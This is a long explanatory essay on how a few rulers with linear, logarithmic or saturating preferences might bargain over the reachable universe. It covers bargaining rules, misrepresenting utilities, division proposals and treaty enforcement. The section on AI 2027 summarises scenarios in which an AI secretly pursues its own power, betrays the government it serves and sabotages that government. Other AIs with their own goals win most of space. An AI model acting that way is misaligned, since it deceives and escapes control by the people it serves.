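| Saturating and logarithmic | 23.8 k | nearly 100% for both | 20.7 k | nearly 100% for both |

Two logarithmic rulers, or two saturating ones with the same k, get half each under both rules.

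The choice between the rules hardly matters to a saturating ruler, but one rule gives the logarithmic ruler twice the share that the other does, so the rulers might well argue about which to use. Nalebuff (2019) describes a negotiation with a company 2,000 times larger than his own over how to divide $5 million in savings. He observes that when two ways of looking at a problem lead to different outcomes, each side picks the one that favours it.

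A ruler with a limited want resembles a creditor with a limited claim on a bankrupt estate, and the literature on dividing such estates is much older. *On the allocation of multiple divisible assets to players with different utilities* (Zehavi and Leshem, 2014) describes a proof that connects the two problems. Among creditors, the Nash solution gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution pays everyone in proportion to their claims. The Talmud gives a third answer in a case where two men hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second man concedes that half belongs to the first, so they split only the disputed half equally, and the second man gets a quarter. The ruler who wants exactly half of R would therefore get a half, a third or a quarter, depending on the rule. One who wanted exactly 20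 k would get practically all of it under the first two rules, but only 10 k under the Talmud's.

### Why easily satisfied rulers get less

The logarithmic ruler's small share illustrates a general theorem. Under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, any opponent gets more from a more risk-averse bargainer than from a less risk-averse one. One bargainer is more risk-averse than another if the first turns down every gamble the second would turn down, and also some that the second would accept. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler published the theorem in 1981, and *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates it.

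The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives a more risk-averse ruler a smaller share because that ruler reaches any given fraction of their maximum utility with fewer resources. A logarithmic ruler needs 10.8% of R to reach 89%, while a linear ruler needs 89% of R.

In the Nash case, the split depends on the percentage by which a little more would raise each person's utility. If a linear and a logarithmic ruler had half of R each, moving 1% of R to the linear ruler would raise that ruler's utility by 2% and lower the other's by 0.1%. Such transfers would keep raising the product of their utilities until the logarithmic ruler had only 5.3% of R. These percentages also measure how much risk each ruler would take. To get another 1% of R, the linear ruler would accept a 2% risk that the talks collapse and leave them with nothing, while the logarithmic ruler would accept only a 0.1% risk.

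Rausser and Simon show that the theorem is fragile. A bargainer who is more risk-averse about almost everything can still be the tougher of the two, if the exceptions are gambles that might end in a breakdown or a very bad deal. They also find that under the Nash solution, toughness is linked to a bargainer's attitude to gambles with bad outcomes, but not to their attitude to gambles with only good ones. For example, the ruler who wants exactly half of R would never risk any of that half to get more, whereas a logarithmic ruler sometimes would. But the first ruler doesn't mind gambles between smaller amounts, which the logarithmic ruler dislikes. Against a linear opponent, the first ruler therefore gets half of R and the logarithmic ruler only 5.3%. The logarithmic ruler gets so little because the first few million k provide most of the utility that ruler could ever have, which leaves them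 too much to lose from a breakdown.

The theorem also does not distinguish disliking risk from valuing each extra unit less. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, find it odd that attitudes to risk should affect a deal that involves no risk. They replace the usual theory with one in which a person can value every guaranteed unit equally and still dislike gambles. Between two such people, the degree of risk aversion no longer affects the Nash solution. A cautious ruler who valued the last galaxy as much as the first could therefore still expect half.

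Risk aversion can even be an advantage if the deal itself is risky. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) covers agreements that might leave someone worse off than no agreement. The more risk-averse that person is, the better the terms they need to sign. Suppose a ruler is asked to trade a safe 10 k for a promise that has a 10% chance of failing completely. A linear ruler would want a promise of at least 11.1 k and a logarithmic ruler at least 13.4 k, while no promise would be large enough for a saturating ruler.

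The bargaining procedure can also affect the split. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* studies two people who take turns making offers and discount the future, and finds that risk aversion may increase a bargainer's payoff. Its results cover a family of utility functions that includes both the saturating and the logarithmic curve. So the small shares in the table depend on the bargaining rules used, and real negotiations could turn out differently.

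### What if the rulers could fight?

A disagreement point of zero is realistic only if a fight would destroy everything. Otherwise, each ruler's chance of winning affects what they can demand.

Suppose again that war destroys a fraction d of R and that ruler A wins with probability p. Two linear rulers then have a surplus of dR, and both rules divide it equally, so:

A's share of R = p(1 − d) + d/2

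If A has a 90% chance of winning a war, A gets 90% of R if the war would destroy nothing, 82% if it would destroy a fifth of R, and 50% if it would destroy everything. The less a war would destroy, the closer a linear ruler's share is to their chance of winning.

The next table gives the Nash solution for a ruler who faces a linear opponent when war destroys nothing.

| First ruler's chance of winning | If linear | If logarithmic | If saturating |
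|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% of R | 0.7% of R | 18.5 k |
| 50% | 50% of R | 5.9% of R | 20.7 k |
| 90% | 90% of R | 41% of R | 22.9 k |
| 99% | 99% of R | 90% of R | 25.3 k |

A saturating ruler who wins a war with probability p gets about ln(Rp/(1 − p)), in units of k. Even one with a 99% chance of winning settles for 25.3 k and leaves the rest to the opponent, because avoiding a 1% risk of losing everything matters far more to them than gaining the extra galaxies. The logarithmic ruler's share depends heavily on power but is always smaller than a linear ruler's at the same odds.

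These results give linear rulers a strong reason to arm. If war would destroy nothing, each extra percentage point of p gains a ruler another 1% of R in negotiation, even if nobody fights. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended Nash's theory to bargainers who can make threats. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas 2006) adds that the cost of arming changes both the disagreement point and the range of possible deals.

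The division rule can encourage or discourage an arms race. In Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, two sides spend resources on weapons to strengthen their threats, which leaves less to share. When the sides are evenly matched, both do best under a rule that requires equal sacrifices, because the disagreement point influences the division least under that rule. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against making threats can save resources.

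A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, finds that the equal-sacrifice rule and a rule that splits the surplus can both support peace without any weapons if the two sides gain enough from trade. The Nash solution always leads to some arming, and if the gains from trade are small, so do all the other rules the paper considers. Two linear rulers who value the same kinds of resources have little to trade, so a better rule might reduce their spending on weapons but would probably not end it.

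### The mutual worth rule

Stuart Armstrong proposed a rule meant to reflect power directly. In his essay *Gains from trade*, he imagines a bargain between a republic that spans a galaxy and a slug that owns at most one leaf. A rule that gave their preferences equal weight would devote much of the galaxy to the slug, so the republic would never accept it.

Armstrong's "mutual worth" rule sets each party's utility to 0 at the default, where each keeps what it has, and to 1 where it also controls everything the other party controls. The parties then choose the outcome with the highest sum of utilities. The republic would gain only a leaf by controlling the slug, while the slug would gain a galaxy by controlling the republic. The rule scales both gains to 1, which magnifies the republic's utility and shrinks the slug's, so the republic's preferences dominate the sum.

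If two rulers start with nothing and each could get at most all of R, the rule gives results much like Nash's. Against a linear ruler, a saturating ruler gets 20.7 k and a logarithmic ruler gets 4.8% of R. But if each starts with half of R, the logarithmic ruler ends up with 72%. Doubling the logarithmic ruler's holding would add only 0.69 to their utility, but the rule scales this gain up to count as much as the linear ruler's much stronger desire for the other half.

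The computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out this bias in a comment on *Gains from trade*. In his example, Alice and Bob each own one unit. Alice has linear preferences. Bob values anything beyond his first unit only a ninth as much, and he places no value on anything beyond 1.9 units. The rule gives Bob 1.9 of the two units and leaves Alice with 0.1, a tenth of what she started with.

Dai's other objection is that if one of two linear parties owns slightly more than the other, the rule gives that party everything. Suppose A holds 50.1% of R and B holds 49.9%. Controlling B's holding would give A 49.9% of R, so each 1% of R counts as 1/49.9 for A and 1/50.1 for B. Each unit therefore adds slightly more to the sum if A has it, so A gets everything. If B acquired another 0.3% of R from A before the talks began, B would get everything instead. Another reader noticed that A would have to refuse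 a gift that made both parties richer if it left B with more than A.

Armstrong accepted Dai's calculations and replied that any sum-maximising rule behaves this way when the possible outcomes lie on a straight line. He argued that people who don't know whom they will meet should still prefer the rule, because they are as likely to win as to lose, and on average it produces a larger sum than its rivals. Dai answered that this depends on whom they expect to meet. If Alice is equally likely to face someone slightly richer or someone with almost nothing, she has a 50% chance of losing everything and a 50% chance of gaining very little. Armstrong agreed that Alice would then prefer the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and said he had assumed complete ignorance about future partners.

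A few rulers would know exactly who the others were, so Armstrong's defence doesn't apply to them. If two linear rulers were evenly matched, the rule would also make even the smallest lead worth half of R, encouraging the arms race that a division is supposed to prevent.

### Drawing lots

Two linear rulers value a coin toss for all of R as much as half of R each. Nash allowed for fair bargains that use chance to decide who gains, and for this pair either method satisfies his solution equally well. A coin toss could be useful for things that lose their value when divided, such as the Earth if both rulers wanted all of it and had no use for part of it.

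A logarithmic ruler would strongly object to this, because a coin toss for all of R is worth only about 31,600 k to them, less than a ten-thousandth of R. The ruler described earlier, who has a second, linear purpose with a weight of a millionth, falls in between. Two such rulers could each keep 13.8 k and draw lots for the rest, and neither would be worse off on average than with an equal split.

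People who like risk, such as the one Tomasik imagines, prefer the lottery. Volij and Winter note that the Nash solution gives two risk-lovers a coin toss for everything, however much they like risk.

Peitler bases the choice of rule on attitudes to lotteries, requiring that nobody can become strictly better or worse off by randomising over different actions. Together with other standard conditions, this rules out the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions and leaves relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's utility from 0 to 1 and maximises the sum. The mutual worth rule reduces to relative utilitarianism when both rulers start with nothing. But relative utilitarianism gives two rulers with linear utilities no guidance on how to split R, because every division and every lottery that hands out all of R has the same sum.

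### Pretending to want everything

All these rules depend on the rulers' preferences, and a ruler can lie about them. The less risk-averse bargainer gets more, so people can increase their payoff by declaring a less concave utility function, meaning one that flattens less, as Kıbrıs (2002) explains in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*. Under the Nash solution, everyone's best strategy is to declare the least concave function they can, whatever the others do. If there is only one good to divide, they then split it equally.

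In the running example, everyone would claim to be linear. A logarithmic ruler who made this claim when bargaining with a truly linear ruler would get 50% of R instead of 5.3%, and reach 97% of their maximum utility instead of 86%. A saturating ruler who did the same would also get half of R, but would gain only a billionth of their maximum utility. That gives them almost no reason to lie, but a small grudge or a wish for extra security would be enough to make them do it, and the linear ruler would then lose nearly half of R.

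The Nash solution's most attractive feature is that it gives the galaxies to the ruler who has a use for them, but this depends on rulers being honest about wants that nobody can observe. Exaggerating further by claiming to love risk wouldn't help, because against a linear ruler it would lead to a coin toss for all of R, which is no better on average than half.

Lying does less damage when there are several goods. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies two people who can both misstate their preferences, under a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. One stable result is the division they would reach if each received the same budget and bought what they really wanted at market prices. *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) finds the same for relative utilitarianism. In the earlier example with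 starlight and metal, ruler A would spend the whole budget on starlight and ruler B on metal, so they would keep all the gains from trade despite lying.

Rulers can gain from different lies under other rules and procedures. Under the mutual worth rule, if each side starts with half of R, a ruler with linear utility could increase their share from half to 72% by pretending that their utility is logarithmic. Osborne finds that in a war of attrition, where each side waits for the other to give in, someone may want to appear more risk-averse than they are.

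### Before or after the rulers grow rich

The timing of the bargain can change the result even if everyone is honest. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider people with quasilinear utility, whose selfish wants level off but who also have another want that doesn't. If Nash bargaining happened now, these people might get most of what they want from the goods that satisfy their selfish wants. Once they were very rich, they would already have those goods, and their remaining preferences would be linear and much harder to satisfy.

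The table shows how sudden the change could be for the ruler whose second purpose has a weight of one millionth. It gives the Nash solution when this ruler bargains with a linear ruler and the disagreement point is zero.

| Total when they bargain | Amount for the ruler with a weak second purpose | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 k | 6.9 k | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 k | 13.8 k | 0.001% |
| 10,000,000 k | 4,500,000 k | 45% |
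| R (1,000,000,000 k) | 499,500,000 k | 49.95% |

Up to a total of a million k, the ruler bargains like one whose preferences saturate, and their share shrinks as the total grows. Beyond that, the second purpose dominates and their share rises quickly towards half. If the ruler agreed to 0.7% when the total was 1,000 k, and the same percentage applied to everything the two rulers later acquired, they would end up with 6.9 million k, when they could have had 72 times as much by waiting.

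The difference disappears if both rulers foresee the growth and understand their own preferences. They would then treat all of R as the total from the start and agree on almost half each, however little they currently held. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the result also depends on how power is distributed and on what would happen without a deal, so the difference reappears if the balance of power shifts in the meantime. A linear ruler who expected the growth would therefore want to settle before a rival who thought of wealth mainly as comfort considered other uses for a galaxy.

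## Which division schemes have been proposed?

Few published plans for dividing space use a formal bargaining rule. Most specify a percentage, a region or a guaranteed minimum, and they are usually meant for states, moral outlooks or all of humanity. Any claim about how a few individual rulers would judge these plans is an inference from the shape of the rulers' preferences.

### A percentage for each side

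Forethought proposes that the United States and China agree on a fixed division of all future resources, such as half each, while neither knows which of them would otherwise take everything. They could also start with a more modest deal, such as one that expires or covers only certain kinds of resources.

Logarithmic rulers would like an even split, because half of R gives each 96.7% of their maximum utility. For two evenly matched linear rulers, an even split is worth no more than a fight that destroys nothing. It suits a saturating ruler and a linear ruler badly, because the saturating ruler would use about 20 k of its half and leave nearly 500 million k idle, all of which the linear ruler could use. Both could do better if the deal let them trade afterwards.

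*AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a more lopsided division. In one of its endings, a superintelligent American AI negotiates directly with a weaker Chinese one. The Chinese AI secretly cares nothing for China and wants to accumulate power and computing capacity forever, which makes it close to a linear ruler. The American AI gets property rights to most of the resources in space, and the Chinese AI gets the rest. The Chinese AI would also let the United States overthrow China's government for "an extra few percent of resources". Three percent of the reachable universe is about 600 million galaxies, which a linear ruler would value more than a country.

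In a follow-up scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, three AIs negotiate the division of space. Two have goals of their own and get 50% and 25%. The third, which serves the United States and its allies, gets the remaining 25%. The first two would probably lose a war, and had recently put their chance of taking over at only 10%. They still get three quarters of space because the third AI wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, and would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything.

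The third AI's choice could be reasonable. A logarithmic ruler with a 90% chance of winning all of R would accept any guaranteed share above 12.6%. Only a linear ruler would see the deal as the loss of three quarters of humanity's potential, which is how the scenario describes it. A quarter of R gives a logarithmic ruler 93% of their maximum and a saturating ruler nearly all of theirs.

### Nearby space for some, distant space for others

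Rulers who care about different places can divide space by location. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy. The deal in AI 2027 is similar, since the Chinese AI's share lies "in the depth of space".

If k is the output of one Sun, a saturating ruler with the Milky Way has all they want, and a linear ruler who gets the rest gives up only a billionth of the starlight. A logarithmic ruler would object to getting just the Milky Way, because with the same k it would provide only 55% of their maximum utility. The Nash solution would give them the equivalent of about 460 million average galaxies.

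Dividing space into layers could suit this ruler better. In a "stratified utopia", the reachable universe consists of shells around the Earth, with familiar human life at the centre, heavily altered or simulated people further out, and the strangest uses of matter at the edge. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the region within half the maximum distance contains only an eighth of the volume. In the running example, a logarithmic ruler given this inner region would reach 90% of their maximum, and a linear ruler given the rest would reach 87.5%.

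But the probes also have to start from the centre, so a linear ruler who gave up the solar system too early might have no energy to reach their own share. They could ask to use the Sun first, and on Armstrong and Sandberg's most optimistic figures they would need it for only six hours. Dividing space into layers also doesn't resolve the conflict between two rulers who both want the Earth.

### Shares for humans and digital minds

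In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider AI systems that could be conscious and get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Such minds might run thousands of times faster than a human brain, cost less to support and feel more intense pleasure. A utilitarian might therefore want to give them everything, which would be disastrous for humans.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: everything for humans, everything for these digital minds, or 99.99% for the digital minds and 0.01% for humans. For someone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. They suggest that from an ordinary human perspective it may be at least 90% as good as the first, because 0.01% of the total, about two million galaxies, would still make humans immensely rich.

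The 90% figure depends on human wants levelling off quickly. In the running example, 0.01% of R is 100,000 k, which satisfies a saturating ruler completely but gives a logarithmic ruler only 56% of their maximum. R would have to be about 10^40 k for that share to give a logarithmic ruler 90%. A linear ruler on the human side would get only 0.01% of their maximum.

In a later work, Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest three minimum levels for humanity and consider the case for each weaker than for the one before:

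- Everyone should have access to at least a "fantastically good life".
- Everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe.
- Humans alive at the time should together control a significant fraction, such as 10%, with broad distribution.

Ord's estimate of the reachable starlight puts a quadrillionth of it at the output of about 100,000 Suns. Giving that much to each of eight billion people would use 0.0008% of the total. The 10% share would give people far more, about one galaxy for every four of them. Bostrom and Shulman also think it very plausible that past generations should get some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation, because others could still carry out their wishes.

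### A fraction or an amount?

The first of these minimums is an amount and the other two are fractions. The difference matters because nobody knows how much there will be to divide. Suppose two rulers expect a total of a billion k, and one of them can choose between a guaranteed 500 million k and half of the actual total. The two offers are equal if the total is as expected. The table shows what share of their maximum utility each kind of ruler would get if the total is instead a million times larger.

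| Ruler | Guaranteed 500 million k | Half of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Saturating | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Logarithmic | 58% | 98% |
| Linear | 0.00005% | 50% |

A linear ruler wants a share that grows with the total, and only a fraction of the total does. A saturating ruler needs enough even if the total is small. Asking for 20 k is the same as asking for 0.000002% of the total if the total is a billion k. But if it turned out to be only 1,000 k, a guaranteed 20 k would still satisfy them and leave 980 k for the other ruler, while the fraction would give them only 0.00002 k.

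A saturating and a linear ruler could therefore divide the universe as lenders and shareholders divide a company's income. The saturating ruler would collect a fixed amount first, and the linear ruler would keep whatever remained. The linear ruler would bear nearly all the risk, which linear rulers don't mind. A logarithmic ruler might want both a fixed amount large enough to rule out disaster and a fraction of the remainder in case the total is huge.

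A guaranteed amount can fail even a ruler with modest wants, who may later discover a second, linear purpose or need a large share for protection. The person with 20 k would be rich but might be defenceless. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to space could quickly dwarf one without it and leave it powerless in a conflict.

A guaranteed amount per person also has no fixed total if people can copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds could reproduce quickly and claim the same basic income as humans, equal payments would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. They suggest limiting reproduction, or requiring anyone who makes copies to share their own voting power with the copies. A similar rule for resources would stop a linear ruler from claiming a billion guaranteed amounts by making a billion copies.

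### Equal claims that people can sell

Forethought imagines that the United States takes charge of some stars and gives every citizen an equal "star credit", a claim to a fraction of them that the citizen can keep, sell or trade. If everyone on Earth got an equal claim to the whole reachable universe, each person would have about two and a half galaxies. With k set to the output of one Sun, a saturating ruler could accept this division and lose almost nothing. A logarithmic ruler would keep about half of their maximum utility, while a linear ruler would lose almost everything and would agree only if they had little chance of winning more by force.

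Equal claims among the rulers alone would be easier for them to accept. Suppose three saturating and two linear rulers each receive a fifth of R. The saturating rulers need only 20 k each, so they could sell the rest to the linear rulers for something they want more, such as a beautiful piece of the Earth. If they did, the two linear rulers would own nearly all of R, even though all five started with equal shares and none made a mistake.

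Russia's vouchers of the 1990s were equal shares of the national wealth, but most people sold theirs while struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about stock markets, and a small number of insiders ended up extremely rich. Forethought argues that something similar could happen with star credits, because early on, only rich and well-connected people may understand what they are worth. Someone who needs money this month might sell a galaxy, even if they would later have wanted many galaxies.

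One safeguard would bar people from committing more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim in early deals. This limits losses from bad decisions, but it also blocks good trades. If the three saturating rulers could sell only a tenth of their claims, the two linear rulers would each go from 20% of R to 23%, and 54% of R would stay with people who had no use for it. A ban on all sales would better protect people who might sell for too little, but it would waste even more.

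The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, has drawn similar objections. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it recommends an international deal and a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Readers on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, described "tickets" to a slice of the universe. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the distribution of wealth before advanced AI carries over into permanent property rights over the cosmos. Some people buy up others' galaxies, and a permanent underclass remains, though it is rich by the standards of 2026. Someone whose wants saturate might lose very little by being in this underclass, but someone who values resources linearly or cares about status would lose a great deal.

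### Auctions

Governments could also auction the stars. Forethought compares this to radio frequencies, which nobody could legally own in the early 20th century. People treated the first serious proposal to auction them as a joke. The first auction in the United States raised more than $600 million, later ones raised tens of billions, and companies now routinely trade frequency licences.

In a fair auction, a bidder with twice as much money can buy twice as many stars. This would suit linear rulers, who would spend everything on galaxies. Saturating rulers would stop after a few and spend the rest of their money on other things, and logarithmic rulers would fall in between. But an auction would reproduce existing inequality in the division of space. If one of five linear rulers had 60% of the money and all five spent everything, that ruler would get 60% of the stars.

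The result also depends on who receives the proceeds. If the five rulers shared them equally, those who bought few stars would be selling their part of the universe to those who bought many. If one ruler received all the proceeds, the others would be paying that ruler for stars nobody yet owned.

### Equal shares of computing power

Computing power is already valuable, so people could divide it long before anyone reaches another star. In May 2024, Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute" as an alternative to a basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot reported that Altman gave no further details.

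A slice of one model's computing power is a fixed amount, so it would become a smaller part of the total as companies built more data centres. It might still satisfy someone whose preferences saturate for a long time. According to the newsletter writer Weeks, Altman later argued for "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", and an OpenAI policy paper proposes a public wealth fund. A stake in all AI companies would be closer to a fraction of the total, so it would better suit people with linear or logarithmic preferences.

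However, a public fund may leave citizens with very little control. Scott Stanford complains in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches* that such proposals give shares to the government without explaining how a citizen would earn a stake, hold it or receive money from it. If a few rulers controlled the government, they would also control the fund.

### One shared AI instead of two territories

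In a comment on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a reader named OscarD proposed that the United States and China build a single superintelligence to manage the cosmic endowment instead of dividing it. Each country would have some influence in the AI's "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which delegates for different values negotiate over what the AI should do. OscarD argued that one agent could make trades between these values more easily than two rival powers could, with less risk of war, threats or a wasteful race. Another reader added that a united civilisation would be in a stronger position if it ever met aliens.

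Linear rulers would care a lot about how the parliament worked. If the AI scaled each ruler's utility from 0 to 1 and maximised the weighted sum, a linear ruler with 51% of the weight would get everything when the only other ruler was also linear. But a saturating ruler with 1% of the weight would get 16 k against a linear ruler with 99%, which is practically all the saturating ruler wants. A logarithmic ruler with 1% would reach 63% of their maximum utility. Linear rulers would need a different procedure, such as one that gave each of them resources in proportion to their weight, which would bring back much of the original division.

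OscarD preferred a version in which the two sides agree on a process of moral reflection and let the AI act on the conclusions of that process. Each side presumably believes it is right and expects the AI to agree. If two linear rulers were each 60% sure that the AI would adopt their values, both would prefer this plan to half of R. Overconfidence can prevent a deal between rulers who might fight, but it would make this deal easier. The plan wouldn't attract a ruler who wanted galaxies full of shrines to their own image, because impartial reflection is unlikely to recommend that.

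A third reader, Michael Dickens, objected that if the two countries could cooperate this closely, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to make it safe. If a shared AI went wrong, every ruler could lose everything, however they value additional resources.

### What space law leaves open

Most of these plans assume that someone has the right to hand out stars. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets all states explore and use outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, but prohibits "national appropriation" of it by claims of sovereignty, use, occupation, or any other means. A government would probably violate this ban if it divided the galaxies with another government or gave its citizens title to stars.

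The treaty is much less clear about extracted resources. The US Space Act of 2015 permits asteroid mining, and Taipei Times (2026) notes that NASA's collection of Moon rocks helped Congress justify property rights in space. Supporters of mining distinguish between owning a place and owning what comes out of it. This distinction stops mattering at a large enough scale. Someone could take Mercury apart to build mirrors around the Sun without ever claiming the planet, and leave no planet for anyone else.

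The Outer Space Treaty doesn't specify how to share sunlight, who may settle an empty galaxy first, or what a private person may own, although it makes states responsible for what their citizens do in space. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step Memo* (2023) proposes that operators establish rights of use by registering the place, timing and type of their activities. It suggests doing this through United Nations guidelines because amending a treaty could take a decade. Such a register might prevent disputes over a crater on the Moon, but it wouldn't determine what fraction of the universe anyone should get.

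Bostrom and Shulman argue that existing property arrangements can't provide a stable framework, since nearly all future resources lie in space, and that states should supplement the Outer Space Treaty. A state can leave the treaty with one year's notice, and rulers who no longer needed anyone's support might leave without notice.

### Who gets nothing?

A division can satisfy every ruler and still leave out almost everyone else. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese public celebrates a peace treaty that is a decoy. Protests bring down China's leaders, who realise that their own AI has betrayed them only when it sabotages their efforts to suppress the protests. Most people later live comfortably, but only a "tiny circle" controls the AIs.

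Small groups also leave out moral views. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns that the correct moral view is less likely to be represented if only a few people hold power. A view that 1% of people hold has about a 5% chance of appearing in a random group of five, but is almost certain to appear in a random group of a thousand. Trade can't protect a value that nobody in the group holds. Animals, future people and digital minds are at particular risk because they depend on others to represent their interests.

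Giving each living person a quadrillionth of the universe would take only 0.0008% of it. This would make no difference to saturating rulers and hardly any to logarithmic ones. Linear rulers would see it as the loss of 160,000 galaxies, and some might refuse. Even those with the slight generosity that Bostrom and colleagues call epsilon-magnanimity might not agree, unless they valued other people's lives at least as much as their own use of the same resources.

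Dividing resources wouldn't by itself protect the people who live in a ruler's share, who could outnumber everyone alive today by many powers of ten. Forethought suggests that agreements could restrict how owners use their resources, for example by banning weapons. The Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040* mentions rules against slavery and torture, and one reader suggests adding a right to leave. That right would help a person in a distant galaxy only if another ruler agreed to take them in.

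## Would an agreed division last?

A linear ruler always gains from a larger share, so they will keep a treaty only while they expect to gain nothing by breaking it. Suppose that two rulers each hold half of R, and one can try to seize the rest but will end up with nothing if the attempt fails. If the fight would destroy nothing, a linear ruler attacks at any chance of success above 50%, while a logarithmic ruler needs about 97% and a saturating ruler needs near certainty. Two evenly matched linear rulers are therefore indifferent to war when they sign, and any lead gives the stronger one a reason to break the deal. If war would destroy a fifth of R, the linear ruler's threshold rises to 62.5%, so the treaty can survive some shift in the balance of power.

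Linear rulers also have more reason to cheat on a small scale, because they would accept about 20 times as much risk as a logarithmic ruler would to gain an extra 1% of R.

### Small advantages compound

If two rulers start out equal and one then grows 2% faster per period, that ruler holds twice as much as the other after 35 periods. After 350 periods they hold a thousand times as much, or 99.9% of the total. If a period is a month, reaching that share takes 29 years.

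The difference is hard to see at first, because the faster ruler's share is only 50.5% after one period. If inspectors could estimate holdings only to within 20%, the faster ruler's lead could stay within that margin for nine periods, and its share would by then be 54%.

A gap can also open without any cheating, if one ruler saves more than the other. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that AI will freeze relative wealth, because everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same return. For shares to stay fixed, everyone would also have to reinvest the same fraction of what they own. A ruler who used up 2% of their wealth every period, while the other reinvested everything, would fall behind about as fast as in the example. A saturating ruler might not mind falling behind unless they feared what the other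 would do with the lead. A treaty between linear rulers would have to specify whether saving more than the other side counts as a violation.

### Holding rulers to the deal

Rulers with nobody above them have no court to enforce their promises to each other. Forethought considers several substitutes for courts that the United States and China could use, and each could also work for a few individual rulers.

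They could grow in step and retaliate against any violation. For this to work, each side has to be able to observe the other's resources, no single violation can be decisive, and both have to care enough about the future. For example, suppose the deal is worth 1 unit per period to a ruler, a breakdown would cut this to 0.8, and the ruler values each period at a fraction δ of the one before. A one-off violation then pays only if it gains more than:

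0.2 × δ/(1 − δ)

This is 1.8 units if δ is 0.9 and 19.8 units if δ is 0.99, so a patient ruler is easier to deter. But patience doesn't help if one violation could win everything permanently, because a patient ruler also puts more value on future ownership.

Rulers might therefore agree to stay vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles so that neither superpower could attack without fearing retaliation. Two rulers could each keep a way to disable the other's AI systems, so that either would need a much larger lead to gain from breaking the deal. This could fail if a ruler can build the decisive technology in secret. The superpowers could count missiles using satellites and on-site inspections, but Forethought warns that whatever a ruler needs to break away from the deal may be much harder to monitor.

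Rulers could also divide resources in stages. The first deal might cover only what they could use within about 20 years, and commit them to negotiate again near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Stages work only if the balance of power stays the same from one deal to the next. Otherwise the side that has become stronger gets better terms the next time, and both sides may race to be the stronger one when the deal expires. A patient linear ruler would have an especially strong reason to race. If the same amount of energy were available every year for ten billion years, the first 20 years would contain two billionths of it, so nearly everything this ruler wanted would depend on the later deals.

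AI might also let rulers bind themselves. A ruler could put an AI system in charge of retaliation and program it to strike back even when that no longer served any purpose. A ruler could also install a system that would damage their own holdings if they broke the treaty. The next table shows how much of R the second system would have to destroy after a successful attack to make attacking not worthwhile, assuming the ruler already holds half of R and would be left with nothing if the attack failed.

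| Chance that the attack succeeds | Linear ruler | Logarithmic ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16.7% | none |
| 75% | 33.3% | none |
| 90% | 44.4% | none |
| 99% | 49.5% | 39% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

A saturating ruler needs such a deterrent only when success is practically certain. When success is certain, all three rulers need the same deterrent, because they all prefer more to less.

The other ruler must be able to check that the system works as described, which might be as hard as checking for hidden weapons. The system could also go off by mistake. If the chance of this were one in a million per year, it would probably happen within 700,000 years.

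A deposit would be less dangerous. Assadi describes a proposal for countries to put money in escrow when they sign an environmental treaty and lose it if they break the treaty. Suppose an undetected violation would gain a linear ruler 1% of R. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, a deposit of 1% of R would be enough to deter it, but if they had only a 10% chance, the deposit would have to be 9%. Someone would also have to hold the deposit, and a ruler strong enough to seize the universe could probably seize the deposit too.

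The rulers could instead build an enforcer together, such as an army that AI systems control and use only against violators. It would have to be stronger than any of them, so capturing it would be the best way to take everything. Forethought suggests that joint design could make the enforcer tamper-proof and easy to verify. Assadi points out that this assumes neither side can sabotage the project. In a 2015 contest for deceptive programming, entrants had to write code that appeared to verify nuclear warheads but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program changed how many bytes of the measurement it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A programming language that allows mathematical proofs about code might have prevented this trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved. Modern AI systems could be harder to check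 than ordinary code, because their inner workings may be as hard to understand as a brain's.

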